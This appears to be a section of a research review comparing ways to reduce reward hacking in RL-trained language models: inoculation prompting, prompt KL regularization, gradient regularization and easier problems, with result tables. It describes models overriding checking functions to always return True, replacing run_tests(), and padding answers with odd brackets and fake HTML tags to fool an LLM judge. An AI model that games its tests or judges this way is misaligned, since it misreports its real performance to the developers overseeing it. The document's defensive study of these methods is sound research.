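In inoculation prompting, the developer permits or even requests the hack in the training prompt, then removes this permission after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the idea as moving the triggers for bad behaviour out of the ordinary range of prompts. If the model hacks because the prompt allows it, training can reinforce the hack without making it a habit under other prompts.

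This worked well in Countdown-Code. The added text said that the environment had a loophole and that the model could override the checking function so that it always returned True. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both already fine-tuned on the contaminated data, hacked in nearly all their training answers but almost never hacked once Khalifa and colleagues removed the text. However, the true reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell early in training and recovered only partly.

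Both results probably occur because GRPO teaches the model almost nothing from a group in which every answer hacks successfully. The hack then has little chance to spread to ordinary prompts, but the model also learns little about solving the puzzle. Both models had hack rates near zero under the ordinary prompt before reinforcement learning, so inoculation may have worked partly by limiting how much training changed them.

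On LeetCode, the effect was incomplete and varied widely between runs. *Steering RL Training* tested several system prompts on Qwen3-4B, with three seeds for each. One gave passing the tests as the model's sole objective. Another presented the problem as part of a search for weaknesses in the training environment and included an instruction to exploit any the model found. The researchers also explained, in a third prompt and as an addition to others, that the model could supply its own evaluation function.

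In all but one of the runs, the model learned to hack during training, as intended. After the researchers removed the prompts, some models rarely hacked and others hacked in almost every answer. The prompt that combined the sole objective with the explanation of the loophole gave the best protection, but it also reduced programming performance the most.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar spread for a run_tests() exploit. Without intervention, the model hacked in 49.8% of its answers under a system prompt matching the one from training. After inoculation, it hacked in 23.3% of answers under the default system prompt and in 39–45% under three others. The standard deviations were between 10 and 17 percentage points, so even the lowest of these averages is a poor guide to the result of a single run. Accuracy was about the same under all four prompts, between 38% and 40%.

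Several differences could explain why inoculation worked so much better in Countdown-Code:

- The Countdown-Code models had seen examples of the hack during fine-tuning, so they probably needed little more than permission. Qwen3-4B almost never hacked before training, so reinforcement learning had to teach it the exploit, and what it learned could carry over to other prompts.
- The Countdown-Code prompt named the exact exploit, while some of the LeetCode prompts only hinted that one might exist.
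- Countdown puzzles are easier for these models than the LeetCode problems are for Qwen3-4B, so a model without permission to hack has a better alternative.
- The LeetCode runs used a learning rate more than 20 times as high, which probably changed the model's behaviour more under every prompt.
- The LeetCode experiment used three seeds per prompt. Khalifa and colleagues report no number of seeds, so a large variation between runs could have gone unnoticed.

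No experiment has changed these one at a time. The most protective LeetCode prompt described the loophole, which suggests that a specific description helps, but writing one requires the developer to know the hack in advance. *Steering RL Training* also warns that naming the loophole makes the method much less general.

Inoculation has another use, which these experiments did not test. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it kept reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment in a larger model. Inoculation could be worth using for that purpose even if the model continues to hack.

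### Keeping the model's reading of the prompt

GRPO training often includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty normally applies to the tokens of the answer. It is not enough to prevent hacking on LeetCode. Wong and colleagues used one throughout, and the model still began hacking in all ten unmonitored runs.

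*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty to the prompt instead. A language model predicts a next token at every position in the text it reads, including the prompt, although nobody normally uses those predictions. Prompt KL regularization compares them with the original model's predictions:

loss = GRPO loss + β × average KL divergence over the prompt's tokens

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change how it answers, as long as its predictions for the prompt stay close to the original ones. The method should work if learning to hack changes how the model represents the task, for example from solving a problem to satisfying a checker.

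With prompt KL regularization, hack rates stayed below 3% in three tasks of different sizes, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. Accuracy on the real task was the same or better. The method changes neither the reward nor the environment, and it requires no knowledge of the hack.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, steering the model by altering its activations on the prompt gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than altering them on the answer. In the second, swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking to a model or reduce it.

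The penalty constrains the model's predictions but not its activations, so the activations could in principle carry different information forward to the answer even if the predictions for the prompt stayed the same. The method may also do less for a model that tends to hack from the start, such as one fine-tuned on contaminated data, because the penalty would hold it close to a way of processing the prompt that already leads to hacking.

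### Favouring flat solutions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also add a term to the training objective, but theirs penalizes large gradients. If J is the average training reward and ∇J its gradient with respect to the model's weights, training maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours flat maxima, where a small change in the weights hardly affects the reward.

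They argue that flat maxima contain fewer hacks. At a flat maximum, small changes to an answer should not change its reward much. The true reward also changes smoothly, because two answers that mean nearly the same thing deserve nearly the same score. So where the training reward jumps between two such answers, it must be wrong about at least one of them, as when an LLM judge gives a wrong answer full marks because of a few odd brackets. The proof assumes continuous actions with random Gaussian noise and a measure of distance between answers, and neither assumption fits text neatly.

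The trainer estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and computing the gradient again on the same rollouts. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% longer.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems, averaged over three seeds for the smaller model.

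| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The benefit was largest with the judge. Without regularization, the models learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while accuracy fell. The gradient grew as this hacking began, which fits the theory. The gains with the rule were smaller. There, the model concentrated on the easy formatting reward, which is not a hack in the sense of exploiting a faulty test.

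Gradient regularization needs no description of the hack, but it may be badly suited to test manipulation. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a reward maximum that is flat but wrong. Replacing run_tests() on LeetCode seems to lead to such a maximum, because the new function checks nothing and almost any change to the solution leaves the reward the same. When every answer in a group hacks successfully, the reward gradient and the penalty for that prompt are also both zero. Their experiments with verifiable rewards cover mathematics, so they don't show whether this happens.

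### Training on easier problems

A developer can also make it easier to earn reward honestly, so that a hack is less often the only passing answer in its group. Wong and colleagues tested this on LeetCode with three training sets of 992 problems, using the same test problems for all three. Qwen3-4B initially scored 20%, 38% and 49% on the training sets.

Hacking took over in all the unmonitored runs on the hardest set and in 60% of those on the easiest, where it also began about 70 steps later. The researchers extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easy problems only delayed hacking, and saw little further change. Easier problems also made hacking less frequent in runs with a probe or an LLM judge.

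Some of the delay in hacking may be because Qwen3-4B learned everything more slowly on the easier sets, which included problems it already solved every time and could learn little from. But models that came to hack on the easiest set still solved about 4 percentage points more test problems than those that came to hack on the hardest, so the easier problems did not simply slow learning down.

The method requires only an estimate of how often the model solves each problem, and no knowledge of the hack. Its effect depends on the model and the task. In Wu and Tang's experiment, easier problems kept Phi-4-mini from hacking, but not Llama-3.2-3B. On the biography task, easier subjects made the probe slightly less effective at preventing hacking. Problems can also be too easy. Prime Intellect found that a secretly rewarded word spread faster when the model had nothing left to learn from the official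 task.

### Comparison with penalties

The table sets these methods beside the penalties and discounts for flagged answers.

| Method | Model and task | Remaining hacks | Honest performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prohibition | Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown-Code | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Lenient prohibition | Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown-Code | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation | Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown-Code | Almost none | Fell, then partly recovered |
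| Discount for flagged hacks | Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown-Code | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Inoculation | Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | From few to nearly all answers | Worst with the most protective prompt |
| Penalty from the reference check | Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | About 0% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Easier problems | Qwen3-4B, LeetCode | 60% of runs hack, instead of all | About 4 points higher among runs that hack |
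| Prompt KL regularization | Three tasks | Below 3% | Same or better than ordinary training |
| Gradient regularization | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, mathematics with a judge | Not given as a rate | 41.0% and 67.8%, compared with 20.7% and 1.9% |

The four Countdown-Code results can be compared because they come from the same fine-tuned model. Among them, inoculation left the fewest hacks, but the discount led to better honest performance. On LeetCode, the penalty led to fewer hacks and better honest performance than inoculation.

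In both environments, however, the flags came from a check that was almost never wrong. A penalty from a lightweight verifier works less well. Most of Wong and colleagues' runs with an ordinary probe or judge ended in hacking, and so did 60% of their runs on easy problems with no verifier. A developer should therefore try easier problems before crediting a verifier with reducing the hacking.

The other results do not allow a ranking. The figure for easier problems is based on runs, while most of the others are based on answers, and runs that qualify as hacking can have very different hack rates. The gradient regularization results measure accuracy under an exploitable judge and might not carry over to an exploit in a test suite. Prompt KL regularization has the best figures of any method that needs no knowledge of the hack. Ranking it against a penalty would require training the same model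 with each method, on the same problems and with enough seeds to see how often each one fails.
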